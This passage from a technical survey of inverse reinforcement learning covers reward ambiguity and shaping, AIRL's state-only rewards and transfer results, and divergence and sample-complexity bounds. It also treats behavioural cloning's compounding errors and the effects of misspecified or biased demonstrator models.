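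Most methods set $\lambda=1$, so the fitted reward measures preferences relative to the expert's randomness. If two experts have the same preferences, the fitted reward has a smaller scale for the more erratic one. The scale doesn't affect which policy is best under the fitted reward alone, but it matters if a designer adds the fitted reward to a term with its own units, such as the cost of fuel.

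### Several environments, discount factors or deadlines

Seeing the same expert under different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity from shaping. Suppose the rewards belong to the outcome states, with unknown values $x_{\text{good}}$, $x_{\text{bad}}$ and $x_{\text{safe}}$, and that $\lambda=1$. When the risky action succeeds half the time, the expert takes it 27% of the time, so its log-odds are −1. When it succeeds 90% of the time, the expert takes it 80% of the time, with log-odds of 1.4. This gives two equations:

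$$0.5\,x_{\text{good}}+0.5\,x_{\text{bad}}-x_{\text{safe}}=-1,$$

$$0.9\,x_{\text{good}}+0.1\,x_{\text{bad}}-x_{\text{safe}}=1.4.$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that the good state is worth 6 more than the bad state. The good state is then worth 2 more than the safe state, and the bad state is worth 4 less, which are the true differences.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Let two experts have the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors, and mark the second expert's quantities with a tilde. Equating the two formulas for the reward gives

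$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]-\tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde v(s')]-v(s)+\tilde v(s).$$

There is one such equation for every state and action, and only two unknowns for every state. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine one of the value functions, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails. The reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward. Suppose the risky action in the example has its own reward. Adding 1 to that reward and subtracting 1 from the rewards of both the good and bad states changes nothing in either environment, because the action always leads to one of those two states. An environment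 where the action sometimes led to the safe state would reveal the difference.

If the reward does not change over time, an episode that ends at a fixed step can replace the second environment. The expert's policy changes as the end approaches, and these changes carry information about the value function. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues to random dynamics and a known final reward. If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent can remain in its starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps, an episode of $d+1$ steps is long enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

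These results assume exact knowledge of the policies. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward when the equations are nearly redundant. If the risky action succeeded 51% of the time in the second environment instead of 90%, the expert's log-odds would change by only 0.06. An error of 0.06 in estimating that change, or about one percentage point of probability, could make the gap between the good and bad states appear to be 0 or 12 instead of 6.

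### The Hessian test

For rewards that are linear in features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the weights $\theta$ and $\theta+\xi$ induce the same trajectory distribution exactly when $H\xi=0$, so a learner cannot tell such weights apart. Here $H$ is the Hessian of the min-max loss, the matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The kernel of $H$, the set of all $\xi$ with $H\xi=0$, consists of the directions in which the change in reward is potential shaping, apart from changes in situations the agent never reaches.

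The kernel of $H$ is the same at every $\theta$, so it needs to be computed at only one. The demonstrations do not affect $H$, because they enter the loss only through a term that is linear in $\theta$. A learner that knows the dynamics can therefore find the unidentifiable directions before collecting any data.

The Hessian depends on how much each action changes the expected future features:

$$H(\theta)=\frac1\beta\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[A_t A_t^{\top}\big],$$

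where $\beta$ is the entropy weight and the vector $A_t$ is the feature total expected after the chosen action, minus the average over the policy's actions. In the risky-action example, let the three features mark the good, bad and safe states. The two actions' expected features differ by $d=(0.5,0.5,-1)$, and at the true weights, with $\beta=1$, the Hessian is $0.197\,dd^{\top}$. Its kernel contains $(1,1,1)$, which adds a constant, and $(1,-1,0)$, which makes the good state better and the bad state worse by equal amounts.

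In the deterministic model of 2008, the Hessian was the covariance of the features. Here that covariance is positive in the direction $(1,-1,0)$ because the outcome varies. The causal model's Hessian excludes this variation, which comes from chance and gives no information about the expert's preferences.

Adding the Hessian from the environment where the risk succeeds 90% of the time removes $(1,-1,0)$ from the kernel, so only the constant remains. The curvature along $(1,-1,0)$ is then 0.05, compared with 0.00004 if the second environment's success rate is 51%. The reward differences are identifiable in both cases, but at 51% the demonstrations contain less than a thousandth as much information about this direction. The paper's bounds on parameter error, covered with the finite-sample results in the next section, weight errors by this curvature.

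### Choosing a representative reward

Another response to the ambiguity is to choose one compatible reward by convention and estimate that. Belomestny and colleagues choose the $v$ that makes the reward as small as possible on average over the expert's behaviour:

$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\big(\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

The solution is unique when $\gamma<1$. Because the allowed changes include adding a constant, the chosen reward always averages zero under the expert. If the commuter's choice is the whole problem and repeats every day, the method assigns 0.22 to the bridge and −1.98 to the tunnel, whatever the true level of the rewards. The researchers present this as a choice of representative, and the criterion does not favour the expert's own reward.

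Their method first estimates the policy by behavioural cloning, using penalised maximum likelihood on one long recording of the expert, and then solves the least-squares problem. The least-squares step is a projection, so it cannot enlarge an error in the estimated log-policy. With high probability, the squared error of the reward is at most proportional to the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the policy class falls short of representing the expert. The second is inversely proportional to the length of the recording, up to logarithmic factors, and is larger when the expert takes longer to move through its usual range of states.

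If the soft Q-function has smoothness $k$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) and the state has $d$ dimensions, a neural-network policy class gives a squared error of order $N^{-2k/(d+2k)}$ after $N$ steps, ignoring logarithms. A lower bound shows that no method can have a better exponent, even when the rewards share a fixed, known shaping term. With $k=2$, halving the squared error takes 4 times as much data in four dimensions and about 180 times as much in the 26 dimensions of the simulated robot arm in guided cost learning.

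The exact projection requires the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run distribution over states. When these are unknown, Belomestny and colleagues approximate them with a finite set of basis functions and prove a separate bound on the extra error.

### Reusing a reward when the dynamics change

The choice among compatible rewards has no effect while the environment stays the same. But if the risky action's success rate rises from 50% to 90%, an agent with the original reward takes the risk 80% of the time. An agent with the shaped reward, which penalises the action itself by 1, still takes it 27% of the time.

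Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where a shaped reward leads to the worst possible behaviour after the dynamics change. From a central state, action $a$ leads to state A and action $b$ to state B, and the agent then returns to the centre. Leaving A earns +1 and leaving B earns −1. Shaping can move these rewards to the earlier actions, so that $a$ earns +1 and $b$ earns −1. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent with the shaped reward keeps choosing $a$, which now leads to B, and its true reward is −1 each time it leaves B. Fu and colleagues use the example to prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that works under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

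Their method, AIRL, builds this restriction into its discriminator:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Once the GAN-style training has made the policy $\pi$ match the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so $f=\log\pi_E$. If $f$ were unrestricted, the learned reward would therefore be the expert's log-policy. AIRL instead splits $f$ into a state-only reward $g$ and a shaping term $h$, and keeps only $g$.

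The recovery theorem says that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ the true soft value plus a constant. At the optimum with deterministic dynamics,

$$g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

for every possible transition. Rearranging shows that $V(s')-h(s')$ depends only on $s$, so it must be the same for all states that can follow $s$. Call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them, and extend the links through chains of states. If the chains connect every state to every other, $V-h$ is constant everywhere, and then so is $r-g$.

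The theorem therefore requires a true reward that depends only on the state, deterministic dynamics, fully linked states and training that reaches its optimum. The linking condition fails, for example, if the agent alternates between two groups of states whatever actions it takes. Adding $c$ to the reward in one group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ in the other then leaves its behaviour unchanged.

Fu and colleagues also state a transfer theorem that does not require deterministic dynamics, but its proof treats states with equal average potentials as if their potentials were equal. The problem appears in the risky-action example, whose three outcome states are linked. A state-only reward of 0 for the good state, −2 for the bad and 0 for the safe also makes the expert take the risk 27% of the time, but at a 90% success rate the expert would take it 45% of the time under this reward instead of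 80%. Cao and colleagues criticise the linking condition for not specifying the role of actions, and give a corrected version. With random dynamics, linking is enough if each state also offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states. The example fails this condition because it has two actions and three possible next states.

### Transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state had a reward. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward and behaved optimally under new transition probabilities. A version whose reward could also depend on actions did only slightly better than random behaviour after the change.

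They then used two simulated control tasks like those in the later PEMIRL tests. In one, a maze's barrier moved after training, and in the other, a four-legged robot lost the use of its two front legs. For each method that learns a reward, they trained a new policy on that reward in the changed environment. The table shows average scores over five runs. Wizwand's *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)* and *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)* also list these scores. GAN-GCL is the trajectory-level GAN form of guided cost learning.

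| Method | Maze, wall changed | Robot, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state and action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state and action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, original policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The two versions of AIRL differ only in whether the reward is restricted to depend only on the state, and this restriction has a large effect in both tasks. In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the robot, it produced a new gait, in which the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, but the score was only 41% of that achieved with the true reward.

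Restricting the reward to states can also hurt imitation when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward, compared with 1,811 for the expert. The difference was small on a pendulum and a swimming robot.

Fu and colleagues add a practical reason why transfer can fail. As a reward is trained against the current policy, it can lose the guidance it gave earlier policies, so it may guide a new policy poorly when that policy starts from scratch. To reduce this loss, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 policies as well as the current one.

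### Later work on transfer

In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied transfer when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. Two environments that would differ enough with unlimited data may then be too similar, as the 51% example showed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference by the principal angles between the two environments' sets of shaping changes. When the angles are large enough, a reward that approximately fits both experts also works under any other dynamics. For a single expert, they prove a weaker guarantee that covers only small changes in the dynamics.

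Work on AIRL has continued to rely on state-only rewards. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) again uses them to recover the reward up to a constant. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how the choice of policy-training algorithm affects transfer and proposes combining different algorithms.

AIRL's early success in the maze has not carried over to every later test. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped* lists normalised transfer scores from May 2026, in which AIRL scored 6 on a flipped maze while two other methods, NEAR and TRIRL, scored 29 and 96. The maze and the scoring differ from those of 2017, and AIRL's results had already varied widely between implementations in the imitation experiments described earlier. Still, the low score suggests that a state-only reward is not enough in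 practice to make transfer reliable. It does not contradict the recovery theorem, which assumes that training reaches its optimum.

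## How closely the fitted policy reproduces the expert (2020 to 2026)

Imitating an expert in an unchanged environment requires a policy that does the same things about as often as the expert, not the expert's own reward. The forward KL limits how far the policy's behaviour can differ from the expert's.

### From divergence to behaviour and return

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. An event can be a single trajectory or a set of them, such as all trips that cross a toll bridge. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance:

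$$\mathrm{TV}(p_E,p_\theta)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_\theta)}.$$

In the three-route example, the driver takes the free route A and the toll route B equally often, while the fitted model gives B and C a probability of 0.25 each. The forward KL is 0.347, so the probability of any event under the model can differ from its probability under the driver's behaviour by at most 0.42. The largest actual difference is 0.25, the probability the model gives to C, a route the driver never takes.

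If every trajectory's total reward lies in an interval of width $R$, the expected returns of the expert and the fitted policy differ by at most $R$ times the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions. When C's rough surface lowers its reward to 4 below that of the other two routes, which are equally good, $R$ is 4. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 1.67 on the expected loss per morning, and the actual loss is 1.

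| Expert and model | Forward KL | Pinsker bound | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes, fitted model | 0.347 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Bridge with probability 0.9 and 0.8, one morning | 0.037 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| The same, 100 independent mornings | 3.67 | above 1 | 0.85 |
| Bridge always, and with probability 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Bridge with probability 0.9, and always | infinite | none | 0.1 |

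A distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound for 100 mornings is uninformative. If the reward adds up over trips, we can instead apply the inequality to the occupancy measures. Their divergence is still 0.037, so with a reward between 0 and 1 per trip, the inequality bounds the learner's loss over the 100 trips at 13.5, while the true loss is at most 10.

The bound is also loose when the expert always does the same thing. For such deterministic experts, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the loss of return is at most $4R$ times the squared Hellinger distance. This squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities, and it never exceeds the KL. For the expert who always takes the bridge, the new bound is $0.04R$, compared with $0.07R$ from Pinsker. Its relative advantage grows as the divergence shrinks,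 because it does not take the square root of the divergence.

A small KL guarantees less about an expert who randomises than about a deterministic one. Lowering a model's bridge probability from 0.9 to 0.89 creates a KL of only 0.0005 from an expert at 0.9, while lowering it from 1 to 0.99 creates a KL of 0.010 from an expert at 1, even though behaviour changes by the same amount. Foster and colleagues' general bound therefore needs a square-root term for experts who randomise, and the size of that term depends on how much the expert's random choices affect its return.

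### Equal returns without equal behaviour

Feature matching gives the guarantee described earlier, which does not depend on the KL. The driver and the fitted model have the same average toll, so they have the same expected reward whatever penalty the reward puts on tolls, even though the model often takes a route the driver never takes.

With finite data, the model matches the sample average instead of the true one. After 100 mornings, the driver's average toll has a standard error of 0.05, so with a toll price of 1 the two expected returns typically differ by about 0.05. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for any test reward in the reward class, the loss of return is at most twice the largest sampling error over the class, plus a bias proportional to the entropy weight $\beta$. This bias is a worst case, and it disappears if the best weights lie strictly inside the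 limit that the learner sets on their size, because the model then matches the sample averages exactly.

### How many demonstrations the fit needs

The same paper also bounds the KL itself. Its main theorem concerns the min-max method with a reward that is linear in $d$ features. It assumes independent demonstrations, bounded features and weights, and a loss that curves upwards in every direction at the best weights $\theta_*$. (If some directions are unidentifiable, the learner can project them out.) It does not require the demonstrations to cover every state, or any reward in the class to match the expert. Once the number of demonstrations $n$ passes a threshold, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to constant factors,

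$$\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta})\;\lesssim\;\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_{\theta_*})+\frac{d_*\log(1/\delta)}{\beta n},$$

plus a remainder that shrinks as $1/n^2$. The first term on the right is the residual divergence, which no amount of data removes. The squared error in the weights, measured by the curvature of the loss, also falls as $1/n$. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning fell only as $1/\sqrt n$ and grew with the square of the horizon.

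The number $d_*$, the effective dimension, compares the variance of the expert's features with the curvature of the loss. If the problem is well-specified and the dynamics are deterministic, $d_*$ is exactly $\beta d$, and classical large-sample theory puts the expected excess KL at about

$$\frac{d_*}{2\beta n}=\frac{d}{2n}.$$

Ten features and 1,000 demonstrations therefore give about 0.005 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability is then wrong by more than 0.05.

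When the problem is misspecified, the fit soon approaches its limit as data accumulates. In the three-route example, $d_*$ is 1, so 100 mornings leave an expected excess of 0.005 nats on top of a residual of 0.347. More mornings would hardly improve the fit, but adding a feature that marks route C would help.

Random dynamics make the min-max method less efficient, because they add to the variance of the features without adding to the curvature. In the example with a safe action and a risky one that pays +2 or −4, the learner fits one weight. The variance of the payoff is 2.617 and the curvature is 0.197, so the effective dimension is 13.3 instead of 1, and the min-max method needs about 13 times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy. Maximum likelihood keeps an effective dimension of $d$ in well-specified problems, but its loss may not be convex.

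The theorem also shows that, close to the best fit, the two directions of KL and the squared Hellinger distance between $p_{\theta_*}$ and $p_{\hat\theta}$ agree up to constant factors. The choice between forward and reverse KL therefore has much more effect on which reward the learner targets than on how it measures the remaining sampling error.

A lower bound shows that the $1/n$ rate for the weights is the best possible in the well-specified deterministic case. Even if the learner already knows that the expert's weights lie in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, every method has a squared error of at least $c\,\beta d/n$ with probability one half for some expert in that neighbourhood. The proof gives $c\approx0.00014$, which is so small that the bound is little help in estimating how many demonstrations a real problem needs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report no experiments.

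### When a reward class helps and when a policy class does

Behavioural cloning has guarantees of the same form. Foster and colleagues analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is maximum likelihood over trajectories. If the policy class $\Pi$ is finite and contains the expert, the squared Hellinger distance between the cloned and expert trajectory distributions is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features, up to normalisation, the bound is of order $d/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Maximum-entropy IRL with a $d$-feature reward class has the same rate in the deterministic case, so neither method has a general statistical advantage.

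The choice between inverse reinforcement learning and behavioural cloning depends on whether the expert's reward or the expert's policy can be described with few parameters. In a deterministic problem with 16 states and 4 actions, an unrestricted policy has 48 free parameters. If a five-feature reward describes the expert exactly and the expert visits every state, 1,000 demonstrations leave an expected KL divergence of about 0.0025 nats for inverse reinforcement learning and 0.024 for cloning. But if the best reward in the class leaves a residual divergence of 0.05 nats, and its effective dimension is still about five, cloning becomes more accurate after roughly 430 demonstrations.

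The reward class suits taxi drivers, since 22 reward weights determined the model's turns for every destination in Pittsburgh. A driver who follows the car in front is better modelled with the policy class, because one feature describes that rule and the rule may not be soft-optimal for any reward built from road types and tolls.

### Do reward learners avoid compounding errors?

A common argument for inverse reinforcement learning is that a cloned policy's mistakes compound once the policy leaves the states in the demonstrations. In the traditional analysis of cloning, the upper bound on lost return grows with the square of the horizon.

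Foster and colleagues show that much of this growth came from the analysis. For a deterministic expert in the policy class, log-loss cloning loses at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, with no separate factor for the horizon. The proof uses the probability that the two policies disagree anywhere along a trajectory. This probability is the same whether the expert or the imitator is in control, so states unfamiliar to the imitator add no extra loss. Foster and colleagues also varied the episode length in experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, scaling the rewards to keep the total range fixed. The loss did not grow with the horizon, and in BeamRider it fell slightly.

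They also construct problems with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1 in which no method can achieve a loss below order $H/n$, even if it knows the dynamics and can ask the expert what to do in any state. Knowing the dynamics can still help with other policy classes, such as those with separate parameters at every time step.

With continuous actions, however, an imitator's error when it acts can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for smooth, deterministic experts in systems where disturbances die out exponentially fast, when the imitator is also smooth and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own dynamics and expert. The learner cannot tell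 from the demonstrations which system it faces, and any policy that imitates well on the data destabilises one of them.

On a test system built from this proof, ordinary cloning drifted badly. Policies that can represent more complicated action distributions did better, and committing to several actions at a time improved them further. Sending no control signal caused larger errors at first, but eventually smaller errors than every learned policy.

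The lower bound covers any method that learns only from demonstrations, and Simchowitz and colleagues explicitly include inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour argue that a learner with access to the dynamics is not subject to the bound, provided that the test reward is in the reward class and the sample estimates the expert's average reward accurately. For example, a car's features might include its squared distance from the centre of the lane. When the learner runs its own policy in a simulator, small steering errors accumulate and raise the average of this feature, so the learner adjusts the reward until the average matches the expert's. Cloning compares the learner's steering with the expert's only at positions the expert reached.

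So the advantage comes from access to the dynamics, together with features that record the drift. A learner that fits a reward lacks this advantage if it estimates the dynamics from the same demonstrations or if its features leave out lane position.

### When the divergence is infinite

The forward KL from a deterministic expert with continuous actions to any model with a density is infinite. Suppose the expert always steers at angle 0 and the reward for an angle $a$ is $-\theta a^2$. The soft-optimal policy is then a normal distribution with variance $1/(2\theta)$, so its standard deviation is 0.1 at $\theta=50$ and 0.01 at $\theta=5{,}000$. The KL is infinite in both cases because the expert puts all its probability on a single angle, which has zero probability under the policy. Total variation doesn't distinguish the two policies either, since it equals its maximum of 1 for every $\theta$.

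Likelihood can still be used to rank these models, because the density at angle 0 rises with $\theta$, but it rises without limit, so no finite weight maximises it. Feature averages describe the fit better. The expert's average squared angle is 0, and the model's is 0.01 at $\theta=50$ and 0.0001 at $\theta=5{,}000$. If the learner limits the size of the weights, the parameter-error and return bounds in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still apply, but both sides of its KL bound are infinite.

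With discrete actions, a deterministic expert causes only the milder problem described earlier, in which no finite weight is best. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes deterministic experts from its theory for the related reason that the entropy term makes the reward identifiable.

The divergence is also infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the expert did. A soft-optimal policy gives every available action some probability, so this usually means the learner has the wrong list of actions or the wrong dynamics. Suppose 1% of a driver's trips use a new road missing from the map. The KL is then infinite for every reward, so the objective cannot rank them. The learner can drop those trips or add a catch-all outcome for unmapped trips with probability 0.01. Either change makes the KL finite, so the objective can rank rewards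 again. With the catch-all, the KL equals 0.99 times the divergence on the mapped trips.

### Behaviour that the expert never shows

The opposite error has only a limited cost. If the model spends a fraction $m$ of its probability on trajectories that the expert never produces, that probability must come from the ones the expert does produce, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_\theta)\ge-\log(1-m),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\le1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}.$$

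In the three-route example, this limits the invented share to 29%, and route C actually receives 25%. Minimising forward KL leads to this because the model can cover route B only by raising the probability of every route with one toll.

The bound depends on how often the model produces behaviour the expert never shows, not on how harmful that behaviour is. A divergence of 0.01 nats allows almost 1% of episodes to consist of such behaviour. That may be acceptable when choosing a route, but not if the behaviour is a collision. Running the optimal policy for the fitted reward, instead of the soft-optimal one, removes much of the unwanted behaviour but loses feature matching. In the example, the optimal policy always takes route A and pays no tolls, while the driver pays 0.5 on average.

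Mixed populations produce the same effect. Suppose there are three routes with zero, one and two tolls. For half the drivers, each extra toll makes a route ten times less likely. For the other half, who may associate tolls with better roads, each extra toll makes it ten times more likely. Overall, 45.5% of trips have no tolls, 9% have one and 45.5% have two. The average is one toll per trip, so the best-fitting single toll weight is zero, which gives each route a probability of one third. The model's forward KL is 0.165 nats. It assigns nearly four times as many trips to the one-toll route as drivers actually make, and it represents drivers as indifferent to tolls when none of them are.

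The return guarantee holds here only for the population as a whole. Drivers from the toll-averse half pay an average of 0.11 tolls per trip, compared with 1 under the fitted policy. If the learner is given each driver's group, it can avoid this by fitting a separate weight for each group.

### Systematic bias

So far the expert has maximised reward plus entropy, at least approximately. People also make systematic errors, and a good fit does not reveal them. In the risky-action example, an optimist with a weight of 1 on the payoff believes that the risk succeeds 80% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. The optimist therefore values the risk at +0.8 and takes it 69% of the time. Under the true odds the risk is worth −1, so a learner that uses those odds can fit this behaviour only with a weight of −0.8. The forward KL is then zero, but the negative weight implies that the expert prefers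 losing.

This mistake matters once the environment changes. If the true success rate rises to 90%, the fitted reward predicts that the expert will take the risk 25% of the time, while an agent with the expert's real preferences and correct beliefs would take it 80% of the time.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identify which errors of this kind are harmless. They treat the demonstrator and the learner's assumed model as two functions from rewards to policies, and call the model robust if the learner always recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. The maximum-causal-entropy model is robust only to a wrong entropy weight. They compare it with the Boltzmann model, which bases action probabilities on the ordinary optimal values instead of the soft ones. The Boltzmann model has the same limitation for ranking all policies, but it recovers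 the correct optimal policies from any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The causal-entropy model lacks this guarantee because a soft-optimal agent may prefer an action that leads to more options over the one with the highest reward.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank policies identically, to 1, for opposite rewards. The error can reach 0.5 if the learner assumes even slightly wrong dynamics or a slightly wrong discount factor. The paper also proves that no continuous behavioural model, including the causal-entropy one, guarantees an error below 1 when the observed policy is slightly wrong.

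These are worst cases, and their causes suggest when they are a concern. For a wrong discount factor, the cause is potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged only if it uses the expert's discount factor. If the expert's factor is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.989, a potential of 5,000 in some state leaves an error of 5 in the reward for reaching it. A reward class with a few bounded features may not contain such potentials, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the class could avoid some of their negative results.

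The result about slightly wrong policies arises partly because the measure used to compare rewards ignores the strength of a preference. By this measure, a commuter who takes the bridge 50.1% of the time and one who takes it 49.9% of the time have opposite rewards. If the temperature is known, neither has much at stake. The concern is more serious when the temperature is unknown, because a very erratic commuter might have a strong preference that barely shows in their choices.

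Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, connect reward error to KL directly. For continuous actions, they construct demonstrators whose policies are arbitrarily close to the assumed model in KL, for every state and reward, but who cause a very large error in the fitted reward. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, so it is unlikely to occur naturally. If the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with constant $c$, they obtain a positive result:

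$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta_E\|^2\;\le\;\frac2c\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_E}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

Here $\theta_E$ is the expert's true reward, and $\pi_{\theta_E}$ is the behaviour the learner's model predicts for that reward. A learner cannot compute this divergence without already knowing the true reward. It can estimate the divergence at the fitted reward, but for the optimist that is zero, while the divergence at the true reward is 0.384 nats. The concavity condition can also fail for the soft-optimal model, as in the two-step problem with random dynamics where the likelihood loss is not convex.

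Hong and colleagues tested the optimistic result in grid worlds and in the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander. They simulated several biases and derived another from real human demonstrations. In these tests, small divergences between the demonstrator and the model did not cause large reward errors.

Earlier simulations were less reassuring about larger biases. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner that knew the demonstrator's type of irrationality with one that always assumed the Boltzmann model, on random decision problems and a driving task. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one grid world, a demonstrator who could look at most four steps ahead went to a nearby reward without noticing a distant one. The Boltzmann learner inferred that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the distant one, and its policy performed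 poorly.

### Can entropy absorb the mistakes?

One reply to these results is that entropy regularisation already accounts for mistakes that are not systematic. The theory supports this when the only error is in the assumed amount of randomness, because that error just rescales the fitted reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds only the condition that the rescaled weights stay within the learner's limits. It also proves that if the expert's behaviour fits a reward close to the true one, the learned reward transfers as well as the expert does, up to sampling error.

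But mistakes can be unsystematic without following the soft-optimal pattern, in which large mistakes are rarer than small ones. A driver might pick the slower of two roads 5% of the time through inattention, whether the difference is 1 minute or 10. If both kinds of choice are equally common and the learner fits a single weight per minute, the best weight is 0.42. The model then predicts the slower road 40% of the time when the difference is 1 minute and 1.5% of the time when it is 10. The fitted weight correctly favours faster roads, but the model reproduces the driver's behaviour badly, with a divergence of 0.35 nats over one choice of each kind. Separate weights for the two kinds of choice would fit perfectly, but the driver would then appear to value a minute ten times as much in the 1-minute choices as in the 10-minute ones.

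Recent work therefore tries to model the demonstrator in more detail. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes optimal behaviour plus decision noise under the true dynamics, despite a large literature on how people depart from expected-utility theory. It tries to estimate the biases themselves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers demonstrators who are still learning, whereas the earlier models of human error it reviews assume a fixed policy. If a commuter tried every route in the first month, a standard method would infer that they had no preference, even if their later choices showed a clear one.

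A more flexible model of the demonstrator is also harder to identify. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner that favours simple explanations cannot recover both the reward and the behavioural model from a single dataset. In the risky-action example, an optimist who likes winning and a realist who likes losing produce identical demonstrations. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the expert's stated odds.
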